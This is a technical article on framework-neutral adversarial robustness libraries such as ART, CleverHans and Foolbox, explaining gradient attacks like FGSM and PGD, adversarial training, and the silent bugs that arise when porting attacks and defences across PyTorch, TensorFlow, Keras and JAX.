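# Framework-neutral robustness libraries for machine learning: sharing attack and defence tools across Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch and other frameworks

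## Attacks, defences and frameworks: the background

A robustness library is a software package for attacking machine-learning models and defending them against attacks. Researchers use these libraries to compare attacks and defences, and developers use them to test a model before relying on it. A framework is the separate software used to build and train the model, usually TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch or JAX. A framework-neutral library works with models from several frameworks through one interface. Such a library is awkward to write because many attacks and defences need access to a model's gradients, layers and training loop, which each framework exposes differently.

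### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. An evasion attack is a method of producing adversarial examples against a trained model. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the earliest known instances to 1988, in work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when two groups showed that adversarial examples existed for the linear classifiers in spam filters. Interest grew sharply in 2013, when two more groups independently used gradients to compute adversarial examples, one of them against deep neural networks for image classification. Researchers later carried out attacks with physical objects, printing eyeglass frames that misled face recognition and putting stickers on road signs so that a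 classifier misread them.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) sets out the notation needed to describe the attacks. A classifier takes an input *x* (for an image, an array of pixel values) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logits are written *Z(x)*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit, since softmax keeps the order.

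The loss *L(x, y)* measures how badly the model does on an input *x* whose correct label is *y*. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to *y*. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on fixed data, whereas an evasion attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. For this, the attacker wants the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to *x*, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel's value increases.

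The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest change an attack may make, measured in a stated norm. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture. The max norm (ℓ∞) measures the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line length of the whole change, and ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ. An epsilon is meaningless without the pixel scale. Papers use both 0 to 255 and 0 to 1, and a budget of 8 on the first scale is about 0.03 on the second. Norms are used because they can be computed, as a stand-in for whether a person would see a difference, but a small norm does not guarantee that the change is invisible.

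Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they require. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and look at the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks further. Score-based attacks use the returned probabilities or logits, often to estimate the gradient from many nearby queries, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the results on the target. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models.

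Black-box attacks are easier to share across frameworks because they need only a function from inputs to outputs, which any framework can supply. White-box attacks need derivatives, which come from inside the framework. White-box access is unrealistic for most outsiders, but people test defences under it because it is the worst case.

### Two gradient attacks

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. In the form that most libraries implement, it reads

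`x_adv = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)))`

The attacker computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Clipping, which the original formula lacked, then returns any value outside the valid range to the nearest end of it. For example, if ε is 0.05 and pixels range from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.98 with a positive gradient moves to 1.03, and clipping returns it to 1.

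A linear model illustrates why the attack takes the sign of the gradient. If the model has a weight *w* for each of *n* input values, the most damaging change under a max-norm budget moves every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then shifts by ε·*m*·*n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight, so for a fixed ε the shift grows with the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007 the output moves by more than 10, though no pixel has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

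Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and their results support this. With ε set to 0.25, a maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For logistic regression, which is linear, the method finds the worst possible change exactly. It raised the error rate of one such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

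A deep network is only roughly linear, however, and the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide further out. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each:

`x_next = project(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)))`

Here α is the step size. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. After each step, the projection brings the result back inside the budget. In the max norm, it clips each pixel's total change to between −ε and ε. In the ℓ2 norm, it scales down the whole change if needed so that its length is at most ε. The attack then clips the image to the valid pixel range, as before.

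Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. For each of several images, they started the attack from 100,000 random points. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, although the runs ended at points far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only the same kind of gradients as PGD would do much better. The conjecture is still unproven, and their evidence came from two small image datasets, but it explains why nearly every robustness library includes PGD.

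Success is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. This depends on the attack as much as on the model. Mądry and colleagues tested one defended network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε at 8 out of 255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. On their MNIST network, increasing PGD from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. A robust accuracy figure is therefore incomplete without the number of steps and starts, and two libraries with different default settings can give different figures for the same model even if neither has a bug.

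DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, instead of raising the loss within a fixed budget. Attacks can be untargeted, aiming for any wrong class, or targeted, aiming for a class the attacker has chosen.

### Attacks on training data and on secrets

Most robustness libraries focus mainly on evasion, but several also cover other attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model during training, so that the trained model performs badly or misbehaves on chosen inputs. In an extraction attack, the attacker queries a model to reconstruct its parameters or build a working copy. In an inference attack, the attacker uses a model to learn about its training data, for example whether it included a particular patient's record.

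This vocabulary comes from work on classifiers, and attention has since moved to other systems. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its taxonomy that concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf. The draft is open for comment until December 18. The older terms still describe what most of the libraries do.

### Defences, by where they act

Some defences transform the input before the model receives it. Compressing an image as a JPEG file, for instance, may remove a fine-grained perturbation. Other defences change the examples used to train the model. A third kind changes the model's architecture or the way it computes predictions. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer, which gives a provable guarantee against changes up to a certain ℓ2 size. Output defences round or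 otherwise blur the scores that the model returns, so that a black-box attacker learns less from each query, but they do little against decision-based attacks, which don't use the scores. Detectors flag inputs that look manipulated, without changing the prediction.

These defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe how Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, and how Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. One recurring fault was gradient masking. If a defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, a gradient attack fails because it has no direction to follow, and the model looks robust. The attacker can get round this by running the real step forwards and using a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. A fair test therefore has to send the attack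 through the defence, and a library has to let its users do this.

Adversarial training has held up better than most. It is an attack run inside the training loop. For each batch of examples, the training program

1. runs an attack, such as PGD, against the model as it currently stands;
2. puts the resulting adversarial examples in place of the originals, or alongside them, with the correct labels;
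3. computes the loss on them and updates the model's parameters.

Then it takes the next batch and attacks the updated model. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a nested problem,

`min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]`

where θ stands for the parameters and δ for any change within the budget. The attack works on the inner maximum and training on the outer minimum. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, implies that one may update the parameters using the gradient at the worst-case input, as if that input were ordinary data. Its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but in the experiments the adversarial loss fell steadily all the same.

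The choice of inner attack affects how robust the trained network is. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and fast-gradient-sign examples and cut their network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, with larger perturbation budgets, networks trained this way overfitted to the one-step attack and had no resistance to PGD. Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained against 7-step PGD, kept 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD. However, its accuracy on clean images fell to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. These CIFAR-10 figures are from 2017 and are of historical interest only, but the trade-off between robustness and accuracy persists. Adversarial training also still requires much more computation, since seven attack steps add seven gradient computations to every parameter update, making it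 roughly eight times the work.

Adversarial training is about the most demanding case for a framework-neutral library. It requires gradients with respect to both the inputs and the parameters, computed thousands of times inside a training loop that the framework normally controls.

### What a framework does

Attacks and defences rely on a machine learning framework. Its basic object is the tensor, a multi-dimensional array of numbers, often held in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). The framework uses automatic differentiation to compute gradients from the model's code, so nobody has to derive them by hand. It also provides ready-made layers for building a network, tools for the training loop that feeds in data and updates the parameters, and support for running the code on a GPU or other hardware.

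Frameworks have carried out computations in two ways, and *EagerPy* (Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, 2020) describes the change from one to the other. Theano and the first version of TensorFlow used static graphs. The programmer first describes the entire computation as a graph of operations, with no numbers in it, and the framework then differentiates, compiles and runs that graph on whatever data arrives. Having the whole graph in advance helps the framework run it fast, but static graphs make errors hard to trace and are poorly suited to models whose structure changes from one input to the next.

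With eager execution, each operation runs as soon as the program reaches it, while the framework records a temporary graph for computing gradients. Early eager frameworks were slower or required less popular programming languages. PyTorch offered eager execution in Python with good speed, and TensorFlow 2 later adopted the same style. Eager and graph execution are now somewhat less distinct, because PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 and JAX can all compile eager-style code into a graph when speed matters.

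The difference affects even what an attack function returns. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a fast gradient sign function for the older style. Calling it adds the necessary operations to the graph and returns a tensor that holds no adversarial example until the user evaluates it. In an eager framework, the same call would return the altered image itself, and PGD would be an ordinary Python loop that the user could stop and inspect at any step. Porting code from one style to the other therefore takes more than renaming functions.

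Keras is a higher-level interface for assembling and training networks from layers. It leaves the computation to a lower-level framework, called the backend. Keras began in 2015, and in its early years the same Keras code could run on Theano or TensorFlow 1, both static-graph systems. It later became tied to TensorFlow alone. Keras 3, released in late 2023, again lets the user choose a backend, now from TensorFlow, JAX and PyTorch, before loading the library. The layers and the standard training routine look the same on each, but the tensors and automatic differentiation are the backend's own. Saying that an attack tool "supports Keras" therefore means little without specifying the Keras version and the backend.

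## Why defences get tied to one framework and what a neutral library must abstract

IBM launched the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) on 17 April 2018. In an article published that day, Muppidi (2018), the chief technology officer of IBM Security, wrote that some existing defences were "very platform-specific". He presented ART as "platform-agnostic" because developers could build defences from the same library whether they worked in Keras or TensorFlow. He also complained that most earlier libraries offered only attacks, so users had to find defences elsewhere.

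Muppidi named no defence that had this problem, and IBM's remedy was at first less "agnostic" than the word suggests. The company's launch text, *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (2018), says the first release supported only TensorFlow and Keras, with PyTorch and MXNet, another framework of the time, to follow. This was about the easiest pair to cover, since Keras usually ran on top of TensorFlow. The trade press still repeated the claim. TechTarget's *IBM's new AI toolbox is designed to protect AI systems* (2018) described a demonstration in which an attack made a model classify a photograph of an eagle, which it had recognised 99% of the time, as something else with 71% confidence. With ART's defences in place, the model again answered "eagle", with 56% confidence. The demonstration is evidence that a defence helped with one picture, but it did not test whether the defence could move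 to another framework.

The complaint was sound, though it applies to some defences much more than others. Defences get tied to one framework partly out of habit. Researchers who publish a defence usually release the code that produced their results, in whatever framework their group uses, and they gain little by porting it. Library developers face the same porting work on a larger scale. According to Rauber and colleagues, these developers had to choose between supporting one framework and reimplementing everything for each, and their users could then be locked into a framework because a library they needed ran nowhere else.

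Defences also get tied to one framework when they need access to the model's layers or training loop. A defence that changes the architecture is built from the framework's own layer objects, so moving it means rewriting the network and usually retraining it. Adversarial training has to run inside the training loop. The detectors described in IBM's launch text look for abnormal activations (the values a layer outputs), so they have to read particular layers. Preprocessing needs no such access, so a developer can write JPEG compression in NumPy, Python's standard array library, and apply it to the inputs of any model.

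A preprocessing defence written in NumPy runs with every framework, but it also blocks gradient attacks in all of them, which is accidental gradient masking. These attacks need a gradient that passes back through the defence, and a framework can differentiate only the operations it carried out itself. TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* gives an example in which one step of a calculation uses NumPy. The result is correct, but the gradient comes back as `None`, Python's marker for a missing value.

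### The same gradient in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX

The input gradient is mathematically the same in every framework, but the code for computing it differs among the three main ones. In the code below, `x` is a batch of images, `y` holds the correct labels and `g` is the gradient.

PyTorch:

```
x.requires_grad_()
loss = loss_fn(model(x), y)
loss.backward()
g = x.grad
```

TensorFlow:

```
with tf.GradientTape() as tape:
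    tape.watch(x)
    loss = loss_fn(y, model(x))
g = tape.gradient(loss, x)
```

JAX:

```
def loss_at(x):
    return loss_fn(model(params, x), y)
g = jax.grad(loss_at)(x)
```

In PyTorch, gradient tracking is a property of the tensor. Silver explains in *Understanding requires_grad, retain_grad, Leaf, and Non-leaf Tensors* that it is off by default for a new tensor and on for a network's parameters. An ordinary backward pass therefore fills in gradients for the weights and leaves the image's gradient as `None`, which works for training but not for an attack. `backward()` stores each gradient in its tensor's `.grad` field, adding it to any value already there, and returns nothing.

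This accumulation can weaken iterative attacks without causing an error. If a PGD loop keeps updating the same tensor and never clears its stored gradient, the second step follows the sum of two gradients and the third the sum of three. The usual command for clearing gradients, `model.zero_grad()`, clears those of the parameters but not that of the image. The attack also leaves gradients on the weights, and in adversarial training these affect the next parameter update unless the training program clears them first.

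TensorFlow instead records operations on a "tape" while a marked block of code runs, then works backwards through the record to compute gradients. By default the tape tracks trainable variables, such as the model's weights, but not ordinary tensors, such as images. Unless the code calls `watch` on the image, its gradient is `None`. The gradient is also `None` if the image is stored as integers, such as 8-bit pixel values, because TensorFlow cannot differentiate with respect to integers. TensorFlow can also return zeros in place of `None`, which is convenient in some programs but hides the failure in an attack. The sign of zero is zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged, and the model appears exactly as accurate under attack as without it.

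JAX's *Automatic differentiation* explains that `jax.grad` takes a function and returns another function that computes its gradient, by default with respect to the first argument. JAX programs commonly pass the model's parameters first, so an attack has to select the image explicitly or, as above, define a function of the image alone. Gradients do not accumulate between calls, but the programmer has to write the model as a function whose result depends only on its arguments, which rules out a model object that changes its own state as it runs.

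Frameworks also differ in smaller ways. Rauber and colleagues note that PyTorch calls an axis `dim` while TensorFlow calls it `axis`, and that PyTorch's `sum` is `reduce_sum` in TensorFlow. A translation table can handle names like these. Argument order needs more care, since PyTorch's losses take the prediction first and Keras's take the label first. If the labels and predictions have the same shape, code that swaps them may run without raising an error.

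### What a neutral library has to settle

Attacks depend on more than a model's gradients. The table lists what a neutral library must handle for every framework, and the tools that depend on each item.

| Item | What the library must supply or settle | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model's output for a batch of inputs | All attacks; nearly all defences |
| Input range | The smallest and largest valid input values | Nearly all attacks; many input defences |
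| Normalisation | The shift and scaling between the raw input and the network | Attacks with a budget; input defences |
| Label format | Class numbers or vectors | Most attacks; defences that train |
| Logits or probabilities | The meaning of the scores | Score-based and gradient attacks; output defences |
| Loss gradient | The derivative of the loss with respect to the input | Fast gradient sign method, PGD; adversarial training |
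| Class gradient | The derivative of each class score with respect to the input | DeepFool and similar attacks |
| Channel order | The position and order of the colour channels | Some image attacks; image filters |
| Training or inference mode | How layers with two behaviours should act | All attacks on such networks; defences that train |
| Device | Where the data sits and at what precision | Everything, mainly for speed |
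| Randomness | Control over random numbers | Random starts; randomised defences |
| Layer activations | The output of a chosen inner layer | Mainly detectors |
| Fitting | A way to train the model | Defences that train |

A decision-based attack needs little more than a model's predictions and input range. ART's wrapper for such attacks accepts a single Python function. According to the ART 1.0 release notes, as reproduced by the package-security service Safety CLI, the library's tutorials used this wrapper to test models on remote servers and Tesseract, a program that reads text from images. Standard evasion attacks don't need fitting or layer activations, unless the attacker trains a substitute model. This is why Muppidi complained about defences in particular. A library can support many attacks on several frameworks but hardly any defences that need access to a model's internals.

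A mistake in one of these items often produces no error message. The attack still returns images, but they fool the model less often than they should, so the reported robust accuracy is too high. Developers have little reason to look for a bug when their model appears robust.

**Predictions and labels.** The prediction function must include every step of the deployed system. If it leaves out a JPEG step, the tester is attacking a different system. Labels come either as class numbers or as one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Keras' *Probabilistic losses* documents a separate loss for each format, while PyTorch accepts class numbers or a vector of class probabilities in the same loss. ART 1.0 accepts both formats and converts to one-hot internally. If accuracy is computed in NumPy from a flat list of predictions and a column of labels, NumPy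 compares every prediction with every label without raising an error. With ten equally common classes, the result is about 10% however good the model is. A tester who makes this mistake only in the attack script will think that the attack was very effective.

The label used by the attack also matters. Nicolae and colleagues describe how ART's fast gradient sign method moves an image away from the model's predicted class if the user supplies no label. If that prediction is already wrong, the attack can push the image into the correct class, and the result may be mistakenly counted as a success for the model under attack. *Adversarial Example Generation*, a PyTorch tutorial by Inkawhich (2018), avoids this by skipping images that the model misclassified before the attack and counting them as errors.

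**Logits and probabilities.** PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* takes logits, whereas Keras's cross-entropy takes probabilities unless the user sets a flag. Giving probabilities to the PyTorch loss applies softmax twice. For example, if two classes have logits of 1.2 and 0 and the first is correct, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap between the logits should be about −0.23, but the second softmax changes it to about −0.13. The sign is the same, so the fast gradient sign method still works and the error can go unnoticed, but an attack that uses the size of the gradient takes smaller steps.

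The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting that requires the wrong class to beat the correct one by a chosen margin, measured in logits. With a margin of 5, the attack can never succeed if the model returns probabilities, because two probabilities differ by at most 1. ART 1.0 no longer tries to infer whether a model returns logits or probabilities and passes the output through unchanged. The virtual adversarial method needs probabilities, and according to the release notes, an added check stops it with an error if the model returns logits, which is better than producing a wrong result.

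**Loss and class gradients.** Both Keras and PyTorch average the loss over the batch by default, so in a batch of 100 images, each image's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be alone. Attacks that use only the gradient's sign are unaffected, but an attack that multiplies the raw gradient by a fixed step size becomes weaker as the batch grows.

Class gradients are harder to get right because the attack needs a separate derivative for each class. When a program requests the gradient of several outputs at once, TensorFlow returns the gradient of their sum without raising an error. Class probabilities always sum to 1, so this gradient is zero apart from rounding error and is useless to the attack. PyTorch's `backward()` and JAX's `grad` raise an error if the output has more than one value, unless the programmer specifies how to combine the values.

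A neutral library could check gradients in every framework it supports by changing one input value slightly, dividing the change in loss by the change in input, and comparing the result with the reported gradient. This test needs only predictions and a loss. JAX runs it on a parameter of a small model and gets −0.6890 by measurement and −0.6900 by automatic differentiation. The test would catch an unwatched tensor or a double softmax if the comparison loss is correct, but it would not catch a budget on the wrong scale.

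PyTorch usually puts the channel axis of a colour image first, while TensorFlow usually puts it last. A network will normally reject an image in the wrong layout, but a smoothing defence may treat the wrong axis as the colour axis, blend red into green and blue, and still return an array of the expected shape. Swapping red and blue within the channel axis also leaves the shape unchanged and only makes the model somewhat less accurate.

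**Training and inference mode.** Some layers behave differently during training. Dropout switches off random units, and batch normalisation rescales values using statistics from the current batch instead of the stored averages it uses at inference. If a tester forgets to switch to inference mode, dropout gives each attack step the gradient of a different random part of the network. Batch normalisation makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in the batch, and it also updates its stored averages, so the attack changes the model being tested. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* warns that people often confuse evaluation mode, which leaves gradients on, with the modes that turn them off.

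Without a shared tensor interface, code that serves several frameworks has to pass its data through NumPy. Rauber and colleagues point out that this requires copying arrays between the GPU and main memory and doing much of the arithmetic on the CPU. A 40-step PGD attack copies data in both directions 40 times. The results should be nearly the same, but NumPy often works at 64-bit precision and the frameworks at 32-bit, so rounding can push an image slightly over its perturbation limit.

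Differences in random number generation matter more. PyTorch draws random numbers from a generator that the user can seed once for the whole program, whereas JAX requires the user to pass a key to each random function and split it to get new keys. If an attack with 20 random starts reuses the same key for each, all 20 starts will be identical. The same seed also gives different numbers in different frameworks, so even a correct port of PGD will not reproduce the original run exactly.

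Defences can also be random themselves, in which case the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many runs, but the tool must be told, or must detect, that averaging is needed. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes how AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of attacks, responds to a randomised defence with an easily missed warning that suggests a different version. That version contains only gradient attacks, which failed against some of the paper's models even though those models were fully differentiable, with no JPEG step or anything else that would obviously break a gradient. A library can therefore handle every item in the table correctly and still overstate a model's robustness.

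Frameworks define layers differently. One model may list a convolution and its activation function as two layers, and another may list them as one. The outputs before and after the activation function have the same shape, so a detector can read the wrong one without raising an error. Nicolae and colleagues acknowledge that the correctness of ART's list of layer names for neural networks "is not guaranteed" and depends on what the wrapper can extract from the model.

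A shared training routine must set the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, and much else. If one of these is left at a different default, the defended network comes out weaker, and people tend to blame the defence. Two older comparisons suggest that frameworks can affect robustness even when no defence is involved. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) trained the same architectures with the same settings in four frameworks. Models from CNTK, a Microsoft framework, were generally the most robust, and those from PyTorch and MXNet were more vulnerable than the rest. In *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022), PyTorch did better than Keras on image networks and worse on recurrent networks, which process sequences. These results do not support an overall ranking of frameworks. Unmatched defaults,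 such as the way each framework sets the initial weights, probably caused some of the differences. Anyone who retrains a defence in a second framework should expect a different robustness figure even if the port has no bugs.

### A worked example: normalisation

For most image models, the program first subtracts a mean from the raw pixels and divides by a standard deviation, so that the inputs centre on zero. The perturbation budget is defined on the raw image, so an attack that adds its perturbation after this normalisation uses the wrong scale.

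An example model has two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two classes. The program normalises each input as *z* = (*x* − 0.5)/0.25, and the model computes a single logit, 2*z*₁ − *z*₂. A positive logit means class 1, and the logistic function turns the logit into the probability of class 1. The input is (0.6, 0.4), and its true class is 1.

Normalising gives (0.4, −0.4), so the logit is 2 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2 and the probability is about 0.77. To raise the loss, an attacker must lower the logit, which means decreasing the first input and increasing the second. With ε = 0.12, the fast gradient sign method moves each input by 0.12. The table compares the correct attack with one that adds 0.12 to the normalised values.

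| Case | Raw input | Normalised input | Logit | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.40, −0.40) | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| ε applied to the raw input | (0.48, 0.52) | (−0.08, 0.08) | −0.24 | 0.44 |
| ε applied after normalisation | (0.57, 0.43) | (0.28, −0.28) | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The correct attack changes the predicted class. The model looks robust to the faulty attack because that attack's real budget was only 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03. In raw units, the logit under the correct attack is 1.2 − 12ε, so the prediction flips once ε exceeds 0.1. With the mistake, the logit is 1.2 − 3ε, and a tester would conclude that the prediction doesn't flip until ε exceeds 0.4.

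The effect can be just as large on a real network. Inkawhich's tutorial attacks an MNIST classifier whose inputs have been divided by 0.3081 during normalisation. When correctly applied on the raw scale, an attack with an ε of 0.3 lowers accuracy from 99.12% to 14.11%. If the same ε were applied after normalisation, it would amount to about 0.09 on the raw scale. The network still has 87.43% accuracy at a raw ε of 0.1, so the mistaken test would probably report slightly higher accuracy than that.

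Inkawhich handles this correctly by converting the image back to the raw scale, adding the perturbation, clipping to between 0 and 1, and normalising again. The tutorial takes the gradient with respect to the normalised image, but this is harmless because dividing by a positive number does not change the gradient's sign. It could matter for an ℓ2 attack on colour images, because the gradient points in a slightly different direction on the two scales if each colour channel has a different divisor.

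Clipping on the wrong scale causes the opposite error, a change that is too large. A white MNIST pixel has a normalised value of about 2.82. If the attack clips it to 1, the pixel becomes a medium grey of 0.44 on the raw scale, a change of 0.56 when the budget was 0.3. The attack's success therefore doesn't show that the model is vulnerable to changes within the budget.

Even official examples use different input scales. TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* attacks a model whose inputs run from −1 to 1 and adds ε on that scale, so its ε of 0.1 equals 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is valid, but the change is half as large as the same ε produces in the PyTorch tutorial.

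Defences have the same problem. A defence that rounds pixels to 16 levels between 0 and 1 has quite a different effect on normalised values that run from −0.42 to 2.82. Before version 1.0, ART normalised the input first and applied the defence afterwards. The developers reversed the order so that one setting would mean the same thing for models with different normalisation, according to the release notes that Safety CLI reproduces. A neutral library can ask the user for the mean and standard deviation, or require that normalisation be the model's first layer, so that everything outside the model works on raw inputs. Either way, it relies on the user to get the normalisation right, because a model file need not record how its inputs were prepared.

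### Three ways to build a neutral library

One way to avoid the problem is to convert the model instead of adapting the tool. ONNX is a common format for moving trained networks between frameworks. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that models kept almost the same robustness after conversion to ONNX, but that conversion to CoreML, Apple's format for running models on its devices, preserved the robustness of image networks poorly. These results support converting a finished model to test it, provided that someone checks the converted copy. Conversion is less useful for adversarial training, because the training code stays in the original framework.

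Otherwise, the developers of a library can put the boundary between shared and framework-specific code in one of three places.

Library developers can write each attack separately for every framework. Each version then runs at full speed and can use anything its framework offers, including layers and training loops. But 20 attacks on four frameworks require 80 implementations, which can end up with different defaults and different bugs. CleverHans took this approach. Several later toolkits avoided the duplication by supporting only PyTorch.

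A library can wrap the model in an object with fixed methods for prediction, gradients, fitting and so on, with one wrapper written for each framework. Attacks call only these methods, so the same 20 attacks and four frameworks now need 24 pieces of code, and a new framework adds one more. ART uses this design, which can cover every item in the table above because a wrapper can offer a method for each. However, data has to be copied if the methods exchange NumPy arrays, and because the list of methods is fixed, a defence that needs something the wrapper lacks has to bypass it.

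Developers can instead use a shared tensor interface. They write each attack once, using general operations such as `sum` and `sign`, and a thin layer translates these into the framework's own. The data stays on the graphics processor. Foolbox does this through EagerPy. The design suits attacks, which are mostly arithmetic on inputs and gradients. It is less useful for defences that rebuild or retrain a network, because a tensor interface does not describe layers or optimisers.

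When a library uses one attack loop for all its frameworks, a bug in that loop affects every user until it is fixed, but it only has to be fixed in one place. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found the same bug in the PGD attacks of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and the PyTorch library Torchattacks. Each returned the attack's last image, even when that image no longer fooled the model and an earlier one had. The bug was in the attack loop, so getting the gradients right for every framework would not have helped.

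## Separate code for each framework: CleverHans and the PyTorch-only toolkits

CleverHans is the best-known library with separate code for each framework, but when Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues released version 1.0 in 2016, all its attacks ran on TensorFlow. Some of its models used Keras, which users had to set to its TensorFlow backend, according to the release notes.

The CleverHans developers wanted to make published robustness results comparable by supplying one trusted reference version of each attack. If researchers each write their own version, according to the library's technical report, a good score may mean that the model is robust or only that the attack was weak. The project later set out to write every attack three times, which fits poorly with the aim of a single reference version.

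### A model interface inside TensorFlow

Early versions of CleverHans had a narrow abstraction layer. CleverHans' *attacks module*, the reference documentation for the TensorFlow 1 code, describes a `Model` class whose main method, `fprop`, takes the network's input and returns a dictionary of outputs, one for each named layer. Other methods return the logits, the output of a particular layer or the parameters. Attacks call these methods instead of code specific to the package that built the network. But the values passed are TensorFlow tensors, and TensorFlow computes the gradients, so the class made CleverHans neutral between Keras and hand-written TensorFlow but not between TensorFlow and PyTorch.

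The CleverHans developers seem to have intended to support backends other than TensorFlow. In the version 2.1 source code, every attack takes an argument called `back`, which names the backend, but any value other than `'tf'` raises an error. The argument was gone by version 3.

Users could also pass a plain function instead of a `Model`, and each attack then had to treat the function's output as either logits or probabilities. Snyk's *How to use the cleverhans.model.CallableModelWrapper function in cleverhans* reproduces code in which DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack treat the output as logits, while L-BFGS treats it as probabilities. A user who passed the same function to all three therefore gave at least one of them the wrong kind of score.

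Static graphs made the attack code harder to follow. The basic iterative attack in version 2.1, a close relative of PGD, contains a Python loop, but the loop only builds the graph. Each pass adds another copy of the one-step attack, so a 40-step attack puts 40 copies of the network's forward and backward computation into the graph before it processes any images. For users who worked with NumPy arrays, the library stored graphs for reuse. They could change epsilon without building a new graph, but not the norm or the number of steps. Once it had stored ten graphs, the library warned that this was inefficient.

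The interface handled preprocessing defences sensibly. In October 2018 a user asked on CleverHans' developer mailing list how to include a preprocessing step, and Goodfellow advised putting it inside `fprop`. The attack then goes through the defence, as a fair test requires.

### Running TensorFlow attacks on PyTorch models

CleverHans first accepted PyTorch models by presenting them to TensorFlow as a single operation. The function that did this, `convert_pytorch_model_to_tf`, has a misleading name, because it does not translate the network. The layers and weights stay in PyTorch. SecML's *c model cleverhans*, part of another security library, documents a wrapper that works on the same principle:

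1. TensorFlow reaches the operation and passes it the current images as a NumPy array.
2. The wrapper runs the original model on them and returns the scores to TensorFlow.
3. TensorFlow computes the loss and its derivative with respect to the scores, and passes this derivative back.
4. The original library carries the derivative back through the network to the image, and the wrapper returns the result.

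This works because of the chain rule. If *z* stands for the logits and *J* for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the input *x*, then

`∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇_z L`

TensorFlow computes the right-hand factor, `∇_z L`, and PyTorch multiplies it by `Jᵀ` without building the whole matrix. The calculation is exact apart from rounding, so an attack written for TensorFlow gets the true input gradient of a PyTorch model.

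People have run CleverHans' attacks on PyTorch models. SecML's tutorial *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Computer Vision)* uses CleverHans' Carlini–Wagner attack to try to make a PyTorch network classify a race car as a tiger. One of Snyk's examples comes from the code for ME-Net, a defence written in PyTorch. The code converts the model so that it can be tested with CleverHans' version of SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from many queries. SPSA needs only the model's outputs, but sending queries still required a TensorFlow session and a converted model.

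The arrangement required both frameworks to be installed and working together, and every attack step copied data between them. TensorFlow had no access to the model's inner layers, which ruled out attacks on a chosen layer. It also had no access to the weights, so it could not train the model, although a user could generate adversarial images this way and pass them to a PyTorch training loop.

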